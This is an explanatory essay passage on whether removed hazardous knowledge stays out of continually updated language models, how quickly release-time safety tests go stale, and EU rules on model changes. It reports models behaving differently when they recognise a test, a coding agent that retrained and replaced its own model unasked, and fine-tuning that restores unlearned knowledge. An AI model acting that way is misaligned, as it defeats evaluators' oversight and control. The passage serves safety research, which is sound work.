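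In the mathematical version, everyone also receives fresh, accurate measurements of the truth. Suppose there are m users, the model gives each user's opinion a weight a, and each user gives the model's opinion a weight b. An opinion that goes from the users to the model and back is multiplied by m × a × b. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, this factor is 0.81, so the feedback fades and everyone converges on the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so the feedback grows exponentially and outweighs the fresh measurements, and the chance that the group converges on the truth is zero.

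This version leaves out the fact that real users check facts and talk to one another. People also trust each opinion less when there are millions of opinions, so a large user base doesn't automatically push the factor above 1. Qiu and colleagues examined real conversations with ChatGPT and found lasting drops in the diversity of users' ideas after some new versions came out, but in other cases diversity rose. The loop could plausibly make a falsehood permanent, but the evidence that this is happening is still weak.

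Rewards based on users' approval can favour a falsehood even without a loop. Suppose 70% of potters believe that tarn glaze needs 8 minutes, and a user approves of 90% of replies that agree with them and 40% of those that don't. The false reply earns approval with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75,

and the true one with probability 0.55. Training on approval then teaches the model to say 8, even if it had started with the right answer. Premise 1 fails here, because "better" has come to mean more popular.

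The result would change if the reward came a day later and depended on how the pots turned out. Cursor's reward for Composer partly works this way because it depends on whether users keep the code, and they are unlikely to keep code that doesn't run. Feedback like this gives a developer much more reason to expect false beliefs to disappear.

### Which beliefs the argument covers, and how soon

The argument is convincing when new data from independent sources often test a belief and mistakes have visible consequences, as with a wrong command in a popular programming language. It is much less convincing for an obscure laboratory detail, a misconception that most users share, or a false belief about the model's own situation that nothing in its work contradicts.

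Even where it applies, the time it takes can vary enormously. If the odds start at R to 1 for the falsehood, each document favours the truth by k to 1, and n independent documents arrive each year, an ideal reasoner reaches even odds after

years = log R / (n × log k).

With R = 1,000 and k = 2, this takes ten documents, which is one year if ten arrive each year and a century if one arrives each decade. Implanting the belief firmly enough to raise R to a million only doubles the time. The quality of the evidence matters more. If each document favours the truth by only 1.1 to 1, the reasoner needs 73 of them, and at 1.01 to 1 it needs almost 700. A developer can estimate R by questioning the model before release, but n and k depend on what people will write and ask afterwards.

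The theorems don't fill this gap because they describe what happens with endless data. Philosophers also disagree about how much the guarantee is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, Gordon Belot objects that it requires reasoners to be arrogantly sure of their ability to find the truth. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) replies that most of the worry goes away if one considers a very large but finite number of observations. A developer might reach that number after a week of updates, or not within the product's lifetime.

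The formula isn't a minimum either. It counts only evidence against the belief, and fine-tuning on unrelated data has removed edited facts without any such evidence.

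## Ways to keep knowledge out while a model goes on learning

A developer can try to keep removed knowledge out of a model by removing it more thoroughly at the start, by controlling each later update, or by removing it again after each update. Many of these methods protect against either relearning or reacquisition, but not both.

### Removal that anticipates later training

A developer can prepare a model for later training before releasing it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, which simulates fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the safeguard survives. The paper reports safeguards that held for thousands of fine-tuning steps. But when Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) added TAR to unlearned image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*, it gave no extra protection. TAR was designed for language models, so this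 is only weak evidence against it, but it suggests that simulating later training may not work in other settings.

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights in a flat part of the loss, where small changes have little effect. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, use a formula that shows how much flatness can help. If training has settled at a minimum of some loss, later training raises that loss by at most about

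½ × curvature × distance²,

where the curvature is the largest in any direction and the distance is how far the weights move. They found that sharply curved minima went with more forgetting. A Llama 2 model that had learned to answer questions about social bias lost 43 points of accuracy on them after 100 steps of training on school science. A model that learned the science first lost only 1 point on science.

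Suppose removed knowledge counts as having returned once the unlearning loss has risen by 2. With a curvature of 4, the weights can safely move a distance of 1, and with a curvature of 1 they can move 2. Making the minimum four times flatter only doubles the safe distance. If each daily update moves the weights by 0.1 in the same direction, the protection lasts 20 days instead of 10.

On small models, Lee and colleagues tested sharpness-aware unlearning and a method that adds noise to internal representations. Both got much worse at keeping the knowledge out within 500 steps of training on the removed material. Invariance methods, a 2025 approach, add a term to the unlearning loss meant to make the removal hold whatever the model trains on next. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) object that TAR, sharpness-aware methods and invariance methods all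 leave the knowledge in weights that the model keeps.

### Moving further from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that unlearning often fails because it changes the weights too little. They tried to make a small classifier forget 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. A control model retrained without those photographs still recognised about half of them, because it had learned from other aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the photographs to about the same level. Further training on only the retained images raised the unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten photographs to nearly 100%, while the control stayed near 50%. A developer who replays old data to prevent forgetting would be training on this kind of retained data.

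The methods that failed had left the weights close to the original model's. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the model by training it on retained images. They also tried training the model to move away from its original weights. Both methods resisted relearning much better than the earlier ones, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

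Lee and colleagues' distillation method moves further still, because the copy starts from random weights. Developers usually have no never-trained control to copy, so the researchers also had new models copy an unlearned model. The new model learns the permitted skills from the old one's outputs but receives none of its weights. To save computing, they also tried starting from a mixture:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise.

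A larger α slows relearning but increases the computing needed for the copying. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That is still close to the computing needed to train a new model, but many developers already distil large models into ones that are cheaper to run, and they could unlearn before distilling. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* proposes repeatedly blending in random weights. If each round keeps 90% of the current weights, about 12% of the original weights' contribution is left after 20 rounds.

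Results were weaker for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method, with α at 0.25, to a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. This made the WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%, and other methods matched that trade-off. The researchers suspect the copying stage was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

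Neither distillation nor paraphrasing the forget set, a much cheaper way to make unlearning last, prevents reacquisition.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Another approach confines dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) did this by controlling which weights each piece of text could update. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers sent the training signal from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small set of units in eight layers, then deleted those units. Even after retraining on two hazardous examples, which is a very light test, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology and only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

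Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the idea into selective gradient masking. Text labelled as dangerous updates only the removable part of the network. Text labelled as safe passes through with that part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it. Unlabelled text updates everything. They tested the method by training a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. After they deleted the removable part, the model needed 350 training steps, or 92 million biology tokens, to match an ordinary model on biology. A model trained without biology or related subjects also needed 350 steps, but one treated with the WMDP researchers' unlearning method needed only 50. Masking made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient.

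The method also worked well when labels were missing. In a test of removing Spanish, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. Once the removable part has learned some Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates that part. This could be useful in continual learning, because no developer can label every incoming document correctly. The developer would have to leave the removable part attached during each update and delete it again before release. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect only in pretraining, on models with at most 64 million weights, where it grew stronger with model size.

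Roland and colleagues' removable modules can produce versions of a model with different combinations of subjects from one training run. With four subjects, they produced five versions, one with none of the subjects and four with one each, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

Both methods have to begin at pretraining, while Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on a finished model. It requires a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. REX works in four stages:

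1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, add copies of them, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the old ones. The router also learns to send each kind of text to the right place.
3. Remove the new experts and clean up what is left with a light round of ordinary unlearning.
4. Reattach the new experts for any further training, then remove them again before release.

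Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, by fine-tuning it on 250 million tokens of ordinary text. With REX, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best of nine conventional unlearning methods, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

This is a strong result on a much larger model than most unlearning research uses. But the hazardous experts were attached during the fine-tuning, as in the fourth stage, so the figures show what a developer who keeps those experts privately can achieve. Someone who downloads the public version can't reattach them, and training it without them could bring back more of the hazardous knowledge.

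### Screening the new data

The developer also has to screen new data to keep the model from relearning what was removed. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous.

The system in the earlier example receives 100,000 relevant tokens a day. If the classifier caught 98% of these too, only 2,000 a day would get through. Reaching 300 million relevant tokens would then take more than 400 years instead of 8, and reaching 100,000 would take 50 days instead of one. The wait would be 50 times longer at any volume of text.

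The real gain would probably be smaller, because the 2% that gets through would contain more than its share of unusual wording, new results and text written to avoid the filter. False alarms also become a bigger problem when hazardous text is rare. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, and one token in 10,000 is hazardous, it discards about 100 harmless tokens for every hazardous one. A vaccine company might lose most of the data it wanted the model to learn from.

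Screening can't prevent relearning from harmless data either, such as the retained images that brought back the forgotten aeroplanes.

### Restricting the update and replaying safety data

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether continual-learning methods also protect safety training. The researchers taught Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on mathematics problems, film reviews or code. The table shows the mathematics results for harmless data and for data containing 10% harmful examples.

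| Method | How it protects safety training | Harmful requests answered (%) | Maths accuracy (%) | Harmful requests answered, 10% harmful data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 76.7 |
| Refresh | Replays safety examples, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2 | 22.0 | – |
| DER | Replays safety examples and keeps the outputs close to the earlier model's | 0.5 | 22.0 | 2.3 |
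| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with safety examples | 0.9 | 22.6 | 16.6 |
| LwF | Keeps internal representations close to the earlier model's | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.7 |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both kinds of training | 16.0 | 22.8 | – |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8 | 23.8 | – |

A-GEM's correction is easy to follow with two weights. Let the gradient on the stored safety examples be s = (1, 0) and the gradient on the user's data be g = (−0.6, 0.8). Their product, g·s, is −0.6. Because this is negative, a step that helps the user would raise the safety loss. A-GEM replaces g with

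g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s = (0, 0.8),

which leaves the safety loss unchanged to a first approximation. This protects only what the stored examples measure, and it worked much less well when the user's data contained harmful answers.

DER was the most reliable method. It needed only 250 stored examples for the mathematics task, and even when 30% of the user's data were harmful, the model answered only 4.8% of harmful requests. With LwF, that rate jumped from 2.7% with 10% harmful data to 55.6% with 20%. But in the tests with 10% harmful data, the model with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. Merging did worst on programming, where MagMax lowered the success rate from 20.7% to 14.6%.

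These results are encouraging, but they concern whether a model keeps refusing to answer, not whether it lacks the knowledge. A developer could try to preserve unlearning in the same way, by storing questions about the removed material and training the model to keep answering them as it did just after the removal. This would probably keep the answers suppressed but not make the underlying knowledge any harder to recover. Alssum and colleagues did not test this approach.

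One problem with replay is that old pretraining data may include the forget set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this. Before each update, the researchers had the model generate its own replay text, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated forgetting when a Llama model with 1 billion weights learned a language for designing computer chips. If an unlearned model generated the text, it should contain little of the removed material. Unlike ordinary training on retained data, the penalty would also keep the model's predictions close to those it made after the removal. The experiments did not involve unlearning, so it is unknown whether the method would prevent relearning.

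They also found two limits to restricting updates. First, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning in their main comparison but forgot more, so training only a small number of added weights is not a safeguard in itself. Second, a model that is nearly full has to overwrite something to learn. A language model stores roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with a billion weights and half its capacity free would be full in 100 to 200 days if it had to store 10 million new bits a day. After that, replay could not preserve everything.

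### Removing the knowledge again

A developer can also let the knowledge return and then repeat the removal. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed a method whose changes to the weights can be stored and used again. Unlike ordinary gradient ascent, a Gauss-Newton step takes into account how much each weight affects the retain set as well as the forget set:

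θ ← θ + ηG⁻¹∇L(θ).

Here L is a loss on the forget set, and G is a table of numbers that measures how much changing the weights alters the model's outputs on retained text. Suppose two weights matter equally for the forget set, so the gradient is (1, 1), but the first matters 100 times as much for retained text. The Gauss-Newton step then points along (0.01, 1), so it changes almost only the second weight. For the same effect on the forget set, it disturbs retained outputs about a twenty-fifth as much as a step along (1, 1). The full table would be far too large for a language model, so the researchers approximate it.

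Eight such steps on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, while a general knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on each of three sets of text. They did the same with models treated with RMU (the WMDP researchers' method) and ELM.

| Later training text | What happened to the hazardous knowledge |
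|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | It returned fully with RMU and ELM. The Gauss-Newton model resisted best |
| Harmless virology and biology papers | The Gauss-Newton model also gave way |
| A small part of the forget set | It returned |

Nearly all the biology knowledge came back. Recovery after training on the harmless papers is mostly relearning, insofar as those papers don't imply the answers. Training on part of the forget set also allows reacquisition.

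The researchers had stored the unlearning change, the difference between the unlearned and original weights. Adding it to the fine-tuned models lowered their accuracy on the biology questions again, even for models trained on part of the forget set. The Gauss-Newton change worked better than the changes from RMU and ELM. Repair can therefore deal with some reacquired knowledge as well as relearning.

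Reapplying a stored change can also overshoot. In the earlier two-weight example, unlearning moved the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so the stored change is (−1, 0). Later training moved them to (0.36, 1.48), which raised the removed answer from 0 to 0.36. Adding the stored change again gives (−0.64, 1.48), so the removed answer is −0.64 instead of 0.

The developer could instead keep the original model private, train it, and apply the change that removes the knowledge only to the copy it releases. The original weights already give the right answer to the new input, so they stay at (1, 1), and the released copy has weights (0, 1). The removed answer is exactly 0, but the answer to the new input is 0.8 instead of 1.4. Repair can therefore undo part of what the customer wanted the model to learn, so the developer should test the new skill as well as the removed knowledge.

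Repair works only if the developer controls the weights after the last round of training. A company that sells fine-tuning can add the stored change before a customer uses the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out, and McKinney and colleagues say their method does not effectively defend open-weight models. If the developer trains a private original instead, anyone who stole it would get all the removed knowledge.

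### What would work for daily updates

None of these tests comes close to months of daily updates. The table shows the later training in each one.

| Method | Later training in the test | Successive updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware unlearning and distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 500 steps on removed material | 1 |
| Larger changes to the weights (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Mostly 10 passes through retained images, sometimes with a few forgotten ones | 1 |
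| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | About 350 steps, half on biology | 1 |
| Removable experts (Jin and colleagues) | 250 million tokens of ordinary text | 1 |
| Replay, penalties and merging for refusals (Alssum and colleagues) | 3 passes through 5,000 to 10,000 examples | 1 |
| Gauss-Newton unlearning and repair (McKinney and colleagues) | 200 steps | 1 |
| Self-generated replay (Marek and colleagues) | Four small tasks in turn | 3 |

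The only test with several updates used a toy model with 2 million weights, which learned addition and then three other operations on numbers. It kept all the earlier skills with replay and lost them without it. A service that trains on a billion tokens a day would get through even Jin and colleagues' 250 million tokens in six hours.

Effects that are small in a single update may also accumulate, as they did in the experiments with repeated deletions from image classifiers. A stored Gauss-Newton change could become less accurate as the weights move away from the ones used to calculate it. The developer would then have to recalculate it, and nobody has measured how often.

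Distillation takes too much compute to repeat every day, but a developer could use it once, to start from a model with little hidden knowledge. Screening new data would then matter most, because that data would be the main way for the knowledge to return. Replay adds little compute. Alssum and colleagues' stored examples amounted to only 5% of the user's data.

For a model whose weights still hold the knowledge, the most practical design is probably to train a private version and remove the knowledge from every copy before release. The developer can delete the experts or add a stored change. Either takes very little computing compared with the update itself, so this design would fit even Cursor's five-hour cycle if the developer also had time to test each copy. It would not work for a model that updates its own weights while people use it, because the developer would have no chance to remove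 the knowledge between training and use.

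## How long a safety test at release stays valid

A developer who removes knowledge again after every update still has to check that the removal worked, because the release test covered older weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues more generally that even a good safety test covers only the model as it was when tested, so the result soon stops being valid for a model that learns from its users.

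CodeBot, the essay's invented assistant, passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware and can give only limited help with exploiting software flaws. Over the next six months it learns from security researchers who discuss such flaws for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them without anyone intending it. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually had a good reason for asking, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal wording of tests and answer them more cautiously than other requests. Chan (2025) gave an earlier version of this argument in a conference keynote, warning that many evaluation techniques assume a static model and fail once models change.

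### When a changed model still passes

Strictly speaking, even one gradient step produces a different model, so a model that trains at all after its safety test is no longer the one that was tested. But its dangerous answers may not have changed, and someone may have tested the new version.

The initiative accepts that a developer who updates a model in batches can test each version, and that frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before deploying it, but Jackson and colleagues name only one test, CursorBench. Cursor is looking for regressions in the product, so a version could pass without anyone asking it about pathogens.

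Ordinary new releases need safety tests too. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases from four model families. It reports that the success rate of attempts to draw out harmful answers rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. For GPT, the rate rose by 18% when the prompts included images but fell by 4% for text alone, so a retest that used only text would have pointed to an improvement.

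Many updates probably don't change the result of a safety test. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored the same on hazardous knowledge before and after training on Wikipedia. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes a similar check on TAR, the method that simulates later training. The researchers tested protected Llama models on hazardous subjects before and after fine-tuning them on economics text, and concluded that the safeguard was compatible with harmless training of this kind.

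But two passes through economics text at a low learning rate are weak evidence about the effects of months of use. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that such defences erode as training continues. It also describes an earlier study in which Qi and colleagues repeated the original tests of TAR and another defence with small changes, such as a new random seed or learning-rate schedule, and found that the original conclusions did not hold.

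There is also reason to expect that drift will make models less safe. Developers currently do most of their safety training last, so no later training weakens it. Continual learning removes this advantage, according to the forum essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* Unlearning loses the same advantage, because later training can weaken it too.

A test result from release is still useful after an update, but only as a starting point. The developer also needs to know how fast the model's score is changing and how far it is from the highest acceptable score. If the highest acceptable score on a hazardous-knowledge test is 40%, a model that scored 26% at release can rise by 14 points and remain acceptable, compared with one point for a model that scored 39%.

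### What the NIST proof covers

A test can also go out of date while the weights stay the same, because people keep finding new prompts. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails (the rules, filters and monitors that block unacceptable requests) is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts the proof from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true mathematical statements that a fixed set of rules cannot prove.

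The proof starts with a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For each forbidden prompt x, the proof uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

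A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, then output the prompt it concerns. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store. If n is a million and the fixed part is 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. This short program would then output a prompt that, according to the checker, only long programs can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept any of these statements, although many are true.

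The paper's result limits what a checker can prove about forbidden prompts. But the unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing this length. For example, a filter that rejects every request is useless, but it lets no adversarial prompt through. Showing that an unprovable statement leads to a successful attack would take a further argument, which the paper does not include. Experience better supports the practical conclusion, since attackers have found ways around many guardrails, and a modern context window allows far too many prompts for anyone to test them all.

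Vassilev applies the result to systems that contain undesirable information and must keep users from extracting it, which is a different risk from the return of removed knowledge. The proof doesn't involve changes to the weights, and it doesn't show how quickly a test result goes out of date. If a model lacks some knowledge, no prompt can extract it from the weights, though a prompt or a search can still supply it.

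NIST recommends continually searching for new adversarial prompts, updating guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. The possibility of new attacks is a good reason to retest even a frozen model from time to time.

### Testing durability before release

A release test measures a model as it is at release. To support a claim about the model three months later, the developer would have to train a copy in advance on the kind of data the product will receive and test it during that training. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose doing this in a sandbox, where simulated users interact with the system over many sessions. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the system's learning, test its abilities and behaviour, then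 resume it.

The updates in the sandbox have to resemble the real ones, so if the product will use LoRA and replay old data, the test should too. The developer also has to state the number of updates, the amount of text and the learning rate, because a finding that the knowledge did not return means little without them. Testing only at the end could miss the point at which the most knowledge had returned, since recovery in some of the relearning experiments peaked and then fell.

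*ContinualDrive* (2026) tested driving software that keeps learning after deployment, adding one type of traffic scenario at a time. The order of the scenarios changed the ranking of the training methods much more than the random seed did. A developer who repeats a durability test ten times with new seeds but the same data order may therefore underestimate the uncertainty of the result.

The result can also depend on the measure. In half of the main runs with one driving planner, the updated version planned routes closer to recorded human ones than the deployed version did, but it did worse on every score from simulated driving, where the software's choices affected what happened next. Question format mattered in a similar way in Hu and colleagues' relearning experiments, so a durability test should include both multiple-choice and open questions.

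A control model that was never trained on the removed knowledge should go through the same updates. Suppose, for illustration, that the unlearned model's score rises from 26% to 30% after 2,000 updates, and the control's rises from 26% to 29%. About three of the four points are then reacquisition, which screening the new data might have prevented but better unlearning would not. The remaining point could be relearning. The safety limit still has to apply to the full 30%, because how the model learned an answer makes no difference to a user. For a large model, the developer would probably have to estimate the split from a smaller pair of models.

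Even many successful runs can miss a rare failure. If 10% of possible futures ended above the limit, there would still be about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that 30 independent runs all stayed below it. Thirty such runs are therefore fair evidence that the risk is below 10%, but not that it is below 1%. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and that the sandbox runs may all settle into the same one. More runs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the others.

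### A date for the next test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares how long an evaluation stays valid to a half-life. To work out the date when a test result stops being valid, a developer has to measure how fast the model's score rises after release.

A model scores 26% on a hazardous-knowledge test at release, and the developer has set a limit of 40%. In the durability test, the score rose by 2 points per 1,000 updates. The product makes 500 updates a week. Then

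weeks until the limit = (40 − 26) / (2 × 0.5) = 14.

The score is 14 points from the limit and gets one point closer each week, so the developer should retest well before week 14, regardless of what the law requires.

The rise of 2 points is an estimate. Suppose it comes from a single run of 2,000 updates, in which the score on 1,000 questions rose from 26% to 30%. The sampling error on the difference is about 2 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8 points. If it were 8 points, the model would reach the limit in seven weeks. Using more questions, or the same questions both times, usually narrows this range.

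A score of 26% is close to what guessing would give on a four-option test, so it can't fall much further. The score may also barely move while the model gets closer to recovering the material, which makes a slow early rise less reassuring than it looks.

A sudden jump invalidates the estimate. If the model trains on a large batch of virology papers in week 3 and gains 20 points, it goes from about 29% to 49% and passes the limit 11 weeks early. Churina and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both saw jumps like this in their experiments, and a straight line through the earlier scores would not have predicted them.

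Small differences between copies of a model might also grow quickly, as they do in the weather. Suppose two copies start 0.01 points apart and the gap doubles every week. After ten weeks they are about 10 points apart. Measuring the starting point 100 times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by less than seven weeks, because seven doublings multiply a gap by 128. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is plausible in systems that keep learning, but they treat how often it happens as an open empirical question.

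Separate copies cause problems even without this effect. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and other companies already train models on one customer's data. Suppose a developer serves 1,000 customers, each with a copy that learns separately. The average copy gains 2 points per 1,000 updates, but ten copies used by laboratories gain 14. Those ten reach the limit after two weeks, when the average score has risen by only 2 points. If the developer tests 50 copies at random, it has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. It would have to test about 260 copies for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Choosing copies by what their customers do would take far fewer tests.

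### Drift limits, logs and certificates

The initiative proposes four responses to safety tests losing their validity after release. Developers could keep a deployed model within some measurable distance of the tested version and retest it automatically if it drifts too far. They could log what the model learns from use. They could separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour. Regulators could replace one-time approval with continuous certification based on live monitoring. The initiative says that none of these is fully developed.

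Setting a drift limit requires a way to measure drift. *RADE* (2026) suggests the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering or declining. If the outcome changes for 12 of 1,000 test requests, the drift is 1.2%. But the paper points out that this measure cannot detect a change in the content of an answer. If a model answered a virology question wrongly last week and correctly this week, it answered both times, so the drift on that question is zero. To detect the return of removed knowledge, the developer would also have to score the content of answers.

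Comparing consecutive versions can also hide a slow change. If each update changes 0.5% of the outcomes, no single update looks alarming, but after 100 updates up to half of the outcomes could differ from those at release. Evaluators should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the test. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually trained models for institutions that want control over their own AI, likewise recommends that evaluators establish what has changed since the starting checkpoint.

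An average over many questions can hide a change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured how much apparent drift was noise, then fine-tuned two models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. This shift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it. Someone tracking whether removed biology knowledge returns should likewise score each topic separately.

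Update logs would help a developer trace a problem afterwards and choose a version to return to. They are less useful as a warning, because harmless documents can bring back removed knowledge without anything in the log looking wrong. If developers split a model into a stable part and a part that changes, the stable part may keep its safety training while the changing part learns the removed material from new data, so evaluators still have to test both together.

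The initiative also hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will eventually make frequent checks practical. If 50 internal features implemented refusal, a developer could check those 50 after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts, and might find damage before it affected behaviour. The tools for this don't exist yet. Checking for removed knowledge would probably be harder, because the evaluator has to look for something that should be absent and may return in a different form.

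### Why retesting is hard

Ideally, evaluators would test a system after each step of learning, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when a general-purpose system adapts often and separately for each user. A week-long evaluation is too slow for a product like Composer, because a five-hour cycle could produce about 33 new versions before the first result. Waiting would also make Cursor's training less effective, since it works best on data from the version about to be updated.

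Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a sound version 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 33 sound versions is 1 − 0.95³³, or about 82%. The developer can demand stronger evidence before rejecting an update, but will then miss more real problems. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), on robots and other agents that learn from demonstrations and corrections, notes that an approval check that rejects every update will let no harmful ones through, but the agent will learn nothing. It recommends also counting the useful updates that were rejected and all the resources used to gather the evidence.

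A reasonable compromise is to run a short test on every version and a full test at fixed dates, or sooner if the short test's results change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers also build in circuit-breakers, which pause learning or return to an earlier version when the system becomes hard to predict. Someone would still have to write tests good enough to trigger them.

Tests also become less reliable with use. If the transcripts of a test enter the training data, the model may learn to pass it without becoming any safer. The opposite error is also possible, because a leaked question with its correct answer would raise the hazardous-knowledge score even if the model had learned only that answer. Evaluators can reduce both problems by testing a copy that isn't learning, keeping the transcripts out of training, and adding new questions. New questions make the scores harder to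 compare, so evaluators also have to keep a few old ones.

A model's reaction to being tested can change from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Fable on a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The mention made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A developer who compared the versions only on prompts that mentioned the benchmark would have seen a fall from 53% to 7%, much larger than the fall from 57% to 34% without the mention. This was a quick experiment on one task, and its author calls the results tentative.

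Models can also do worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compares how agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations, and finds that all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially. Both experiments studied the choices agents make rather than what they know. A model that lacks a fact can't reveal it in either setting, but one that has regained the fact might withhold it only when it recognises a test.

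Finally, a retest happens only if someone knows that the model has changed. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a customer may be relying on a test of an earlier version. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and the agent itself, without being told to. Retests scheduled around planned updates would miss such a change. To catch it, the operator would have to compare a fingerprint of the weights in use with a stored fingerprint of the tested weights, and retest if they differ.

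## What laws and company policies require when a model changes

A developer can estimate when a safety test will go out of date, but few rules require a new test on that date. Most use other triggers, such as a "substantial modification", an amount of computing, or the release of a much more capable model. The company that made the change usually decides first whether it counts as a trigger.

### High-risk systems in the EU

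The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models they are built on. Its most detailed rules on changes cover "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those used for purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, or built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system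 or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

If a system keeps learning after release, changes to its algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the first conformity assessment. Article 43 of the Act also requires the technical documentation to describe these changes. The provider of a hiring system could therefore plan to retrain it every month on new applications, set limits on how far its accuracy may vary, and have the whole plan assessed once.

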